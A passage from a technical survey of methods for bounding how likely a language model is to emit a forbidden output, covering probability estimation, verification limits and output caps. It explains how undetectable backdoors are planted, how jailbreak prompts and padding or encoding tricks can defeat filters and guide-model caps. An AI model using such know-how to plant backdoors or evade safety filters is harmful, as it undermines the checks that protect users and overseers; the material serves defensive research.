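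Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a target output without searching for prompts that elicit it. Its more successful version, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's last internal state for each of n random prompts. It splits each state into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This turns 65,000 states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the target. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and the estimate is accurate only if they are.

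Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. On the four-layer model, the random walk had an average loss of 1.48 and quadratic logit decomposition had 2.16. Giving the same best-fitting answer for every target had a loss of 2.62. A single estimate would receive a loss of 1.48 if it were 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high, so even the best method was rough.

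In theory, extrapolation can work where search is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a sensible probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. However, this estimate would be the same whether or not any permitted input has that hash, so it cannot show that an eliciting region is empty.

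In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published a method that also works on internal states but replaces the recombination step. It starts with a population of states and scores each by how close the model is to ranking the target token first. It discards the states that score below a threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies at random, keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real states. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If half survive every time, the estimate after 30 rounds is about one in a billion.

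On the same small models, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets because it found no eliciting prompt. Quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more across targets. It did better or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, while quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates counted much more.

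Parulekar and Liu name three sources of bias in their method. The fitted distribution differs from the true one, the random moves may be too few to explore each level fully, and some of the states the method reaches may not correspond to any text. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The reference values are also uncertain at probabilities this low, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected only about four times in 4.3 billion samples.

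Importance sampling can support only a lower bound on the region's measure. If its estimate is correct on average and never negative, it exceeds 20 times the true measure at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ therefore gives a lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence. An estimate of zero gives no comparable upper bound, because the samples may have missed the region.

### Bounds for one prompt

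Once the prompt is fixed rather than random, the only randomness left is in the model's choice of tokens. Certainty is possible here because the model's token probabilities are available. One short calculation gives the probability that a reply is exactly the ten-token code, but calculating the probability that the code appears anywhere in a reply is much harder, because an enormous number of openings could precede it.

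Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability of an unsafe reply by building a tree of possible replies, in which each branch is a token with its probability. They close a branch as unsafe as soon as the text so far breaks the rule, and as safe if the reply ends without breaking it. All other branches stay open. The probability of an unsafe reply is at least the total probability of the unsafe branches, and at most that total plus the probability of the open branches.

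Suppose the secret is one token long, and the model's first token is "No" with probability 0.90, "Yes" with probability 0.07 and the secret with probability 0.03. The unsafe total is then 0.03. The method next extends the most probable open branch, "No". If the reply ends there with probability 0.8, then 0.72 is safe and 0.18 remains open, along with the 0.07 for "Yes". The probability of revealing the secret is therefore provably between 0.03 and 0.28, and further steps can only narrow this range.

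The method requires a rule that, once broken, stays broken however the reply continues, such as "never contains the code." It also requires access to the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not publish.

Wadhwa and colleagues compared the tree with a simpler method that samples whole replies and adds up the exact probabilities of the different ones it finds. The tree had 100 runs of the model per prompt and the sampler about 1,000. The table gives the share of prompts for which each method proved at least a 10% chance of an unsafe reply, averaged over six models:

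| Unsafe output | Longest reply | Tree | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked email address | 16 tokens | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Stereotype | 48 tokens | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Toxic text | 32 tokens | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The sampler kept finding the same likely replies again, which did little harm on very short outputs and a lot on longer ones.

A model with a low share of provably risky prompts may still be unsafe. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, had no provably risky prompts for stereotypes or toxicity, but the search used nearly its full budget on them, so most of those cases were probably undecided. At these settings, the search also cannot establish the small probabilities that matter for the access code, because it saves time by setting unlikely tokens aside without examining them. These tokens account for 2 to 8% of the probability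 on average. All of that probability has to count as possibly unsafe, so the upper limit on the probability of a leak cannot fall below it.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) drop the upper bound on the probability of a harmful reply and make the lower bound as tight as they can. They compare the model's internal states on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies, and take the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". They then search for harmful replies, prioritizing branches that are both probable and aligned with this direction, and add up the exact probabilities of the ones they find. A poor direction makes the search less efficient, but the total is still a valid lower bound.

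In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, and replies containing words from a short list were counted. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no such reply, which gave a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 4.9%. The guided search proved that the probability was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a user who sent the prompt a million times would have at least a 45% chance of getting such a reply. The true probability could lie anywhere between 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9%, a range of almost five orders of magnitude.

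Like Cooper and colleagues' search for leaked text, this search can disprove that a model suppresses an output but cannot prove it. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) states the same limit for a related method.

Sampling can extend bounds on single prompts to a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues put 50 random jailbreak prefixes in front of one request for an email address. For Llama 3.2 3B, 29 of the 50 prompts were provably risky, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 72% for the share of provably risky prompts in the whole distribution. For Qwen3-4B, 21 were provably risky, and the interval was 28% to 57%. A developer could use the same procedure to bound the share of provably safe prompts, if the search could prove enough prompts either safe or risky.

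### Why a small measure does not stop an attacker

A small measure μ protects against an attacker who guesses. If the attacker draws m prompts from D, the chance that at least one elicits the output is at most mμ. But most attackers start from a prompt and change it, so the distance from that prompt to the eliciting region matters more than the region's measure.

The isoperimetric inequality implies that a region of large enough measure is close to most inputs, but a region of tiny measure can still be close to every input, as the region for "audit override nine" is. Each token added to such a phrase makes the region about 32,000 times smaller but adds at most one substitution to its distance from any prompt. For a ten-token phrase, the region's measure among 50-token prompts is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, yet every such prompt is within ten substitutions of one that elicits the code.

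An upper bound on the measure of the eliciting region certifies that no prompt elicits the output only if the bound is smaller than the probability of the least likely prompt. Sampling is not a practical way to get a bound that small. For uniformly random prompts of 50 tokens, it would take three times as many draws as there are prompts, so testing every prompt once would take fewer runs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

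A cleverer search might find eliciting inputs that poor sampling missed, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no feasible search would. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

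Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which can check signatures but can't feasibly produce them. The firm adds a checker to the network that reads most of the input as a message and a small part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's answer. If the signature has 256 bits and each message has one valid signature, the eliciting region fills 2⁻²⁵⁶ of the input space, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. But any input can be turned into an eliciting one by changing only the small part that holds the signature.

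Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered network differs from the original, even if they have the full network or have already seen other eliciting inputs. Further training may not remove the difference either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

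This construction does not hide the checker, so an engineer who inspects the weights might notice it. A second construction hides its backdoor, but it applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer of random weights. The firm uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. It hides a pattern in them so that adding a secret vector to any input reverses the network's answer. Distinguishing these numbers from untampered ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract to find the secret vector.

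This result limits certificates as well as tests. Suppose a fast procedure issued only true certificates of robustness and usually issued one for honestly trained networks of this kind. It could never certify a tampered network, because every input to such a network is close to one that elicits the output. Running the procedure would therefore reveal the tampering, which is infeasible by the theorem. If the lattice assumption holds, no such procedure exists.

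The argument does not apply to every network. If we can prove from the weights that a network has a small Lipschitz constant, the certified radius is valid no matter who chose the weights or why, and no backdoor can change the output within that radius. Smoothing also protects against backdoors whose triggers change the input by much less than the noise, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a malicious trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

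The constructions also depend on how much the attacker controls. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model can pick up the trigger rule from those labels only if the rule is learnable, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule based on one secret position was learnable for both attacker and defender, while a cryptographically hard rule was learnable for neither.

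But Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger, and random sampling would almost never supply them if the trigger is rare. The result is also about recovering the rule from such examples, not about detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover an attacker who sets the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training.

Removing a backdoor may be easier than finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or having access to the model's weights. Whether this works depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control.

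## Proving that no input at all produces the output

Removing one backdoor does not show that no other input elicits the output. Ruling out every other input requires determining whether the eliciting region is empty.

A single input that elicits the output disproves the claim that none does, and anyone can check it by running the model. If the region of such inputs has a large measure, random sampling soon finds one. If every search fails, the question is harder, because the region may be empty or merely hard to find.

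Trying every prompt is not feasible, so a usable proof has to cover enormous groups of inputs at once.

### Exact verification of small networks

Many networks are built from a simple operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Bollig gives a small example that computes the larger of two numbers:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

Suppose the unwanted output is any number below x₁. There are infinitely many inputs, but each of the three ReLUs either outputs zero or leaves its input unchanged. Only four combinations of these behaviors are possible, depending on whether x₂ is positive and whether x₁ is larger than x₂. Within each combination, the network computes a linear formula. If x₁ is at least x₂, the output is x₁, and otherwise it is x₂, which is larger than x₁. The four combinations cover every input, so the unwanted output never occurs.

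Exact verifiers automate this kind of case analysis. In the worst case, the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU, so 300 ReLUs allow up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Good verifiers rule out most of these early, but *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes exact methods as intractable for deep transformers. Faster methods replace each operation with upper and lower limits on its result. In transformers, the errors in these limits build up from layer to layer until the final limits are too loose to prove anything useful.

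### Transformers and inputs of any length

Better software might help, but complexity theory limits how much. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text and return a number. A transformer "accepts" a text if the number is 1, and the problem is to decide whether it accepts any text at all. A safety filter has this form. So does a language model if we only ask whether its top choice after a prompt is the first token of the code.

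Whether any input produces a given output is undecidable for one class of transformers, so no program can answer the question correctly for every member of the class. These transformers use "hardmax" attention, in which each position attends only to the tokens with the highest score, and they receive detailed information about each token's position. The proof constructs transformers that accept a text only if it describes a valid arrangement of tiles whose neighbours must match, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such an arrangement exists. The result holds even if the number of bits in each calculation grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

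*The Counting Power of Transformers*, by Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), proves undecidability for a much simpler class of transformers, with only two layers of ordinary softmax attention and no information about the order of the tokens. Such a transformer can count how often each token occurs and check whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation. Deciding whether it accepts at least one text is therefore as hard as deciding whether such an equation has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

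A small change to a model's rule for producing an output can make the shortest eliciting input far too long to find by searching. Suppose a transformer accepts a text with x copies of "a" and y copies of "b", at least one of each, exactly when x² − 2y² = 1. The shortest such text has five tokens, because 3² − 2 × 2² = 1. If we change the coefficient 2 to 61, the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the shortest accepted text has almost two billion tokens.

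Limiting the length of the text or the precision of the arithmetic makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, studied transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. One of their examples accepts only texts that list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter and a separator after each, which takes 96 symbols. The same kind of list with 30-digit numbers takes 34 billion symbols. A more elaborate construction makes the shortest accepted text grow doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer.

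| Transformer | Length of text | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax attention, detailed position information | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Two softmax layers, no position information | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Each position attends to one other | Unlimited | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
| Fixed number of bits per value | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Any class that includes the first row | At most n tokens | Decidable, NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |

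EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. The problem in the last row is NP-complete if we count a limit of n tokens as adding n to the problem's size, and NEXPTIME-complete if we count only the number of digits in n.

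### What this means for one trained model

Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every transformer in a class, but not a proof about a particular one. Real systems also have a limited context window, which makes the problem decidable and excludes the two-billion-token text. A deployed assistant can therefore have no input that produces the output, even if the same network without a length limit would have one.

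The NP-completeness result is more relevant to real systems. A prompt that elicits the output is a short proof that such prompts exist. If there were also always a short proof when no such prompt exists, and a computer could check it quickly, then the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists believe is false. So we should expect that some transformers never produce a given output but that there is no short proof of this.

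The transformers in these hardness proofs are artificial, and a trained model may be much easier to analyse. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, describes relating such worst-case results to trained models as a central challenge for the field. But ordinary training does not guarantee an easy case. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoored networks that look honestly trained, and no efficient method can certify them if the cryptographic assumption holds.

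Sälzer and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that their results do not rule out incomplete methods, which may return "unknown". A developer needs only one proof for one model, and can choose a design that makes the proof easy.

### Tokens that can never be the top choice

For some outputs, a global proof needs only the model's last layer. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Each token i in the vocabulary has a list of weights wᵢ, and its score is wᵢ·h. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score.

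Suppose h has two numbers and the vocabulary has four tokens:

- A has weights (4, 0).
- B has weights (−2, 3).
- C has weights (−2, −3).
- K, a token in the access code, has weights (1, 0).

K's weights are half of A's plus a quarter each of B's and C's, so its score is always the same weighted average of their scores. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The scores of A, B, C and K are 40, −20, −20 and 10 if h = (10, 0), and −40, 20, 20 and −10 if h = (−10, 0). K can tie for first place only if h = (0, 0), where all four scores are zero.

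Geometrically, K lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C. With more tokens and dimensions, the triangle becomes the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the weights of all the other tokens. A token strictly inside the hull is never the top choice, whatever the prompt and however many layers come before the last one. If one of the code's ten tokens is inside it, greedy decoding never outputs that sequence of tokens. The proof doesn't need to analyze the rest of the network because it covers every possible hidden state, including those that no prompt produces.

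Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, turn the test into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly. For token t, it looks for a hidden state h and the largest possible r > 0 such that, for every other token i,

(wᵢ − wₜ)·h + r‖wᵢ − wₜ‖ ≤ bₜ − bᵢ

Here bᵢ is a bias, a fixed number that some models add to a token's score, and r is the radius of the largest ball of hidden states in which t scores highest. The program also limits each number in h to between −100 and 100. If it has no solution, t is never the sole top choice within those limits.

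The example has no biases. If h = (x, y), K scores above A only if x < 0, above B only if x > y, and above C only if x > −y. Adding the last two conditions gives 2x > 0, which contradicts the first, so no h satisfies all three.

If K had a bias of 1 and the others had none, K would come first at h = (0, 0) even though it lies inside the triangle. The convex hull test is therefore valid only without biases, while the linear program works with or without them.

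A solution to the linear program gives a hidden state at which t ranks first, but there may be no prompt that produces this state, so the solution does not show that the output is reachable.

### How often such tokens occur

Solving a linear program for every token would be slow, so Grivas and colleagues first tried a quick search. It starts with h equal to the token's own weights. If another token comes first, the search reflects h across the boundary where the two tokens tie, and repeats this up to 2,500 times. They then solved the linear program only for the tokens that never came first in this search.

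None of the seven language models tested, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had a token that could never be the model's top prediction. Of the 143 translation models tested, 13 had such tokens, and all 13 came from one collection of 32 models. There were more than 400 of these tokens, mostly single characters and fragments of garbled text, and only two were word stems.

These models are small by today's standards, but larger hidden states probably make such tokens even rarer. With random weights and a vocabulary of 10,000, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens once the hidden state has more than about 30 numbers, and current models have thousands. In so many dimensions, almost every token is at a corner of the hull.

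A developer could create such a token deliberately by replacing the token's weights with an average of other tokens' weights. An outsider might be able to confirm the result, since *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes a way to identify these tokens from a model's outputs, without access to its weights. This approach has two problems.

The first is that the model may be able to write the same text with different tokens. Both word stems that Grivas and colleagues found came from rare ways of splitting words that the model could also write with other tokens. To block the access code as text, a developer would have to block every way of splitting it into tokens.

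The second problem is that random sampling can still produce the token. In the example, all four tokens have a probability of 25% when h = (0, 0), and K's probability peaks at 26% near h = (0.12, 0). More generally, suppose a token's weights are the average of k other tokens' weights and the model has no biases. The token's probability p is then the geometric mean of theirs. This is at most their ordinary average, which is at most (1 − p)/k, so p is at most 1/(k + 1) after every prompt. Averaging 999 tokens gives a limit of 0.1%, provided that sampling uses the full set of probabilities. This limit is a global certificate, but it also makes the token almost unusable in harmless replies. Removing the token from the vocabulary would be simpler and would reduce its probability to zero.

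### Proofs about a region of hidden states

The unwanted output is often appropriate for other inputs, so a developer cannot rule it out for every hidden state. A safety filter, for example, should label ordinary prompts harmless but never give that label to a harmful prompt. Kezins and colleagues try to prove that a filter never gives the harmless label within a region of hidden states that stands for harmful prompts.

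Their filters are transformers that end in a single score, w·h + b, which a function called the sigmoid converts to a number between 0 and 1. The filter flags a prompt if this number is above a threshold. The sigmoid preserves order, so the lowest score in a region also gives the lowest output. If the region is a box in which each number hᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lowest score is

Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

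For w = (2, −1), b = 0, h₁ between 1 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 4, the lowest score is −2, at the corner (1, 4). If the filter flags this corner, it provably flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one step per dimension.

Researchers trained filters based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran each one on 10,000 toxic texts. They drew either a single box around the resulting hidden states or several smaller boxes around clusters of them, rotating each box to fit the data closely. Every box contained points that the filter would not flag.

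This result was almost inevitable for the single boxes, because some of the 10,000 texts had outputs between 0.002 and 0.070, well below every threshold in the study, and a box around all the texts contains those points. Running the filters on the texts is enough to show that the filters miss some toxic text, and it also identifies the texts they miss.

A box can also fail even when the filter flags every text inside it. Suppose the hidden states have 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and each number varies evenly and independently between −1 and 1. If w has length 1 and gives every number equal weight, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The worst corner of the box scores 64 below the average, which is more than 100 standard deviations away. There may be no text with a hidden state near that corner. Kezins and colleagues cannot convert such a point back into text, and they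 check only the filter's last layer, so they have no proof that any prompt reaches it.

Even a successful proof would cover only prompts whose hidden states fall inside the box. For the Llama filter, a single box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of 100 new ones, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. Other kinds of harm might fall outside entirely. The proof about K avoided this problem because its region included every possible hidden state. For a smaller region, a global certificate also needs a proof that every harmful prompt falls inside it, which is difficult because it again requires analysing the whole transformer.

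They also fitted normal distributions to the hidden states and calculated how much of each distribution the filter would flag. With the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless test texts, the results were:

| Filter | Share flagged, fitted distribution | Share flagged, 100 toxic test texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 100% |
| BERT | 55% | 86% |

The first column is exact for the fitted distribution, but real texts may not follow that distribution. The gaps of 20 and 31 points suggest that the fit was poor for two of the filters. Counting how many real texts a filter flags and computing a Clopper–Pearson interval would not require assuming that the texts follow the fitted distribution.

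### More outputs than prompts

Greedy decoding gives each prompt only one reply, so if outputs are longer than the prompts, there are more possible outputs than prompts and some outputs are unreachable. For example, there are about 10²⁷⁰ texts of 60 tokens, and at most one in 10⁴⁵ of them is the reply to some 50-token prompt. This argument doesn't rule out any ten-token outputs, because 50-token prompts far outnumber them.

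*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2026) extends the argument to prompts made of freely chosen activations, as in Fort's experiments. If each of the m input positions holds d numbers between −r and r, and differences smaller than ε don't change the output, the model can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. The maximum length at which most texts could still be reachable therefore grows in proportion to m. Beyond that length, each additional token divides the maximum share of texts that can be reached by the vocabulary size.

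They tested this by optimising one to five input positions to make a model output a chosen text. Success rates stayed high for texts up to a certain length and then fell sharply, and this length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of positions. The theoretical limit on length was 8 to 20 times the measured one, or 5 to 11 times after they accounted for the actual shape of the model's internal states.

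The argument shows that unreachable outputs exist but does not identify any. It also does not rule out a model producing a ten-token code, which is far below the limit. Length alone does not keep a secret safe either, because a model that has memorised a long document may reproduce it from a short prompt.

### What a short prompt cannot reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) proves that certain outputs are unreachable, but only for a single attention layer. An attacker adds k tokens in front of a fixed text of m tokens. At each position, the layer outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token.

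Let a be the share of the weight on the attacker's tokens, and let V be the maximum length of their vectors. Without the attacker, the output has a component of length s at right angles to the target. Adding the attacker's tokens shrinks this component to (1 − a)s, and their vectors can cancel at most aV of it. The target is therefore unreachable if (1 − a)s > aV for every a the attacker can achieve.

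Attention assigns each token a positive number and then divides by the total to get its weight. If an attacker's token can get at most c, and the fixed tokens have g in total, then a/(1 − a) is at most kc/g. So no prompt of k tokens reaches the target if

s > kcV/g

For example, if V = 1, s = 1, g = 20 and c = 1.65, the theorem rules out every prompt of up to 12 tokens. With c = 148, it does not rule out even one-token prompts.

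If the attacker's embeddings can be as large as those in the fixed text, then s is at most V and g is at most mc, so the condition can hold only when k < m, meaning the attacker has fewer tokens than the fixed text. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker whose prompt is longer than the developer's fixed instructions. The target is also one exact vector, whereas many hidden states lead to the same token, and a real model has many layers. The theorem is correct, but it does not certify that a language model never outputs a particular token.

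Their experiments instead give evidence that many outputs can be produced. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to 10 tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. For three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, they succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the true next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 most likely tokens without the added prompt. For targets drawn evenly from the whole range of likelihoods, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7B.

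Some of the least likely tokens could be produced with prompts of four tokens or fewer, so a low probability after ordinary text is weak evidence that a token is suppressed. The search found no prompt for the other 54% of targets. They may be unreachable with 10 tokens, or the search may have missed a prompt that works.

### What a long prompt can reach

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) argues more broadly that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some longer prompt can bring it back. If this were true of every rare output, a global certificate would be possible only for outputs with a probability of exactly zero.

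The argument treats a language model as a mixture of two sources of text. The text comes from a badly behaved source with probability α, and otherwise from a well-behaved one. If the bad source is a thousand times as likely as the good one to produce a given prompt, that prompt multiplies the odds that the text comes from the bad source by a thousand.

Suppose that each sentence from the bad source multiplies these odds by e^β on average. The bad source then comes to dominate after about ln(1/α)/β sentences. The theorem guarantees that some prompt brings the model's average behaviour to within ε of the bad source's level, with a length in sentences of

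(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

For α of one in a hundred million, β = 5 and ε = 0.01, this prompt length is about five sentences. Making α a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences. Another common defence, generating 16 replies and returning the best-behaved one, adds about half a sentence. Under these assumptions, a limited context window offers almost no protection.

Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable, then prompted the original with sentences from the copy. The original became disagreeable after about three sentences, as the formula predicted. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times as large as before safety training. If so, safety training could reduce α from e⁻⁶ to e⁻³⁰ without making the required prompt longer.

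The theorem requires the bad source to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the good one however long the text becomes. These conditions are much stronger than a nonzero probability. A general trait such as disagreeableness may come close to meeting them, but a single memorised secret probably does not, because a model that gives the access code only after "audit override nine" need not contain any source that keeps giving the code after unrelated prompts.

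A nonzero probability of producing the code does not guarantee that some prompt makes it more likely. Suppose a model includes the code at random in one sentence out of a billion, whatever the prompt contains. The theorem does not apply to this model, because a bad source would give the code in most of its sentences, and the probability that this model does so falls below any fixed α greater than zero as the text gets longer.

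Token K is another counterexample. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but no prompt of any length raises K's probability above 26%. An output's probability can therefore be proven to stay below a fixed limit for every prompt, even if that probability is never zero. Some methods impose such a limit on whole replies by comparing the model with a second one.

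## Capping the probability of the output for every input

The simplest cap is a probability of zero. If the company adds a final step that withholds any reply containing the access code, the system never outputs the code as an exact string, whatever the prompt. Proving this requires no knowledge of the model or of which prompts elicit the code.

The check has to run on the finished text because different token sequences can produce the same characters. If the assistant displays its reply as it writes, the system must also hold back anything that could be the start of the code. Otherwise a user sees nine of the ten tokens before the filter acts and can find the last one in at most 32,000 guesses.

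The guarantee covers only the exact string, so the assistant could still output the string with hyphens between its characters. The company can block that version too, but a user can invent a new encoding and explain it in the prompt. *LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes syntactic censorship, which concerns the form of a text, from semantic censorship, which concerns its meaning. It argues that semantic censorship of outputs is impossible because language models can follow such encoding instructions.

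### A guide model without the prompt

A developer can instead limit every text that doesn't resemble permitted ones. Most encodings of the access code look nothing like customer support, so this limit covers them without a list. VALID, the method of Emde and colleagues, works this way. It combines a large general model L with a small guide model G, trained only on permitted text:

1. L writes a candidate reply y to the prompt x. Let L(y | x) be the probability of that reply and N its length in tokens.
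2. G computes its own probability for the same text, G(y), without the prompt.
3. The system releases y if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. Otherwise it discards y and starts again. After T failed attempts it declines to answer.

To derive the cap, fix one text y and one prompt x. If y fails the test after this prompt, the system never releases it. If y passes, then L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y). The chance that L writes y on any one attempt is at most L(y | x), and there are at most T attempts. So the probability that the whole system M outputs y is

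M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

L's probability depends on the prompt x, but the test replaces it with the limit on the right-hand side, which depends only on the text. The cap therefore holds for prompts of any length and in any language, including jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

For a text of 10 tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1, the factor 2^(kN) is 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.05, G(y) is about 10⁻¹³ and the cap is about 10⁻⁷. At 0.01 per token, G(y) is 10⁻²⁰ and the cap is about 10⁻¹⁴. Each token multiplies the cap by four times its guide probability, so a text that averages more than 0.25 per token has a cap above 1, which has no effect.

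A stronger jailbreak can make the system less likely to release the text. Suppose a prompt leads L to write the second text with a probability of 0.1 per token. That is 10 times the guide's probability per token, above the permitted ratio of 4, so the system rejects the text every time. To get it released, the attacker needs a prompt that lowers L's probability to at most 0.04 per token on average. At 0.04, L writes the text about once in 10¹⁴ attempts.

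### Caps in practice

Emde and colleagues tested VALID with three permitted domains: Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical question answering. The guides had between 34 and 184 million parameters, and the large models had 2 to 8 billion. In every domain, when k was set so that the system rejected 10% of permitted test texts, 95% of the forbidden test texts had a cap below 10⁻¹⁰. For the median forbidden text in the medical test, the cap was about 10²⁴ times smaller than the probability that Llama 3 8B assigned to the text after an ordinary prompt.

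To measure how much the caps reduce accuracy, they chose k so that every forbidden text in the medical test set had a cap below some value ε. They then scored the system on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if Llama 3 8B chose the right answer and a written-out version of that answer would pass the test. The score was 73.4% with no cap, 66.7% with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰.

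Allowing L more attempts can recover some of the rejected replies. If half of L's candidates for a permitted question pass, ten attempts answer it 99.9% of the time, while every cap rises only tenfold. More attempts don't help if the correct answer is always rejected.

The guide can be a poor model of medicine, because it only has to tell medical text from other text. Emde and colleagues found that their medical guide performed much worse than the full system when it answered the questions itself.

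### One text or many

Each cap applies to one exact text, but many different texts can usually do the same harm. If a billion paraphrases each have a cap of 10⁻¹⁴, the probability that the system outputs any of them is at most 10⁻⁵. That bound is still useful, but with 10¹⁴ paraphrases it would rise to 1 and guarantee nothing.

The requirement in the PubMedQA test limits only the largest cap in the forbidden set, not the total. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a hundred thousand forbidden texts could each reach the limit after the same prompt, and the system would then always output one of them. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that one would want to limit the total, but they consider this intractable because the set is enormous and nobody can describe it precisely.

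Scaling the threshold with text length creates another weakness. Suppose an attacker gets L to surround a forbidden text with standard phrases from the permitted domain, and the guide gives each added token a probability of 0.5. With k = 2, each added token doubles the cap. If the guide's probabilities for the forbidden part stay the same, 47 added tokens raise the cap from 10⁻¹⁴ to above 1. The system would then release the combined text no matter how likely L was to write it.

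Emde and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which the attacker prompts L to start its reply with a string chosen to mislead the guide. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker can't see the guide's scores and the guide wasn't trained on the forbidden material. Padding with standard phrases seems easier, because the attacker only needs to know what permitted text looks like.

### The copyright bound behind the method

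VALID adapts a test that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, designed to stop models from copying their training data. For each copyrighted work, they compare the model p with a "safe" model that had no access to that work. If p never gives any text more than 2ᵏ times the safe model's probability, then for any set of texts S,

p(S | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(S | x)

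The proof adds up the limits on the individual texts. Because k does not grow with length here, the same factor applies to the whole set. S can be the set of all texts that a court would consider too similar to the work, and nobody has to list them.

A fixed threshold also prevents the padding attack, because adding tokens can only lower a text's guide probability. But it penalises long replies. If L gives each token of a permitted reply a probability of 0.1 and the guide gives each 0.05, the ratio of L's probability for the reply to the guide's doubles with every token. To allow 100-token replies of this kind, every cap must include a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

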